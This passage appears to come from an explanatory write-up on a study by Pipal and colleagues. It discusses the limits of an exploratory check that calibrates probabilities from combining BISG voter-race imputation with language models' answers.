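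Pipal and colleagues call this check exploratory. It supplements their main analysis and offers an alternative to a way of combining BISG with language models' answers that had produced overconfident probabilities. The label fits because the check covers only one kind of regression, two outcomes, and a sample from one state in which they deliberately overrepresented minority voters. The confidence intervals for both errors after calibration exclude zero, so chance is unlikely to explain them within this sample, but other data could give a different result.
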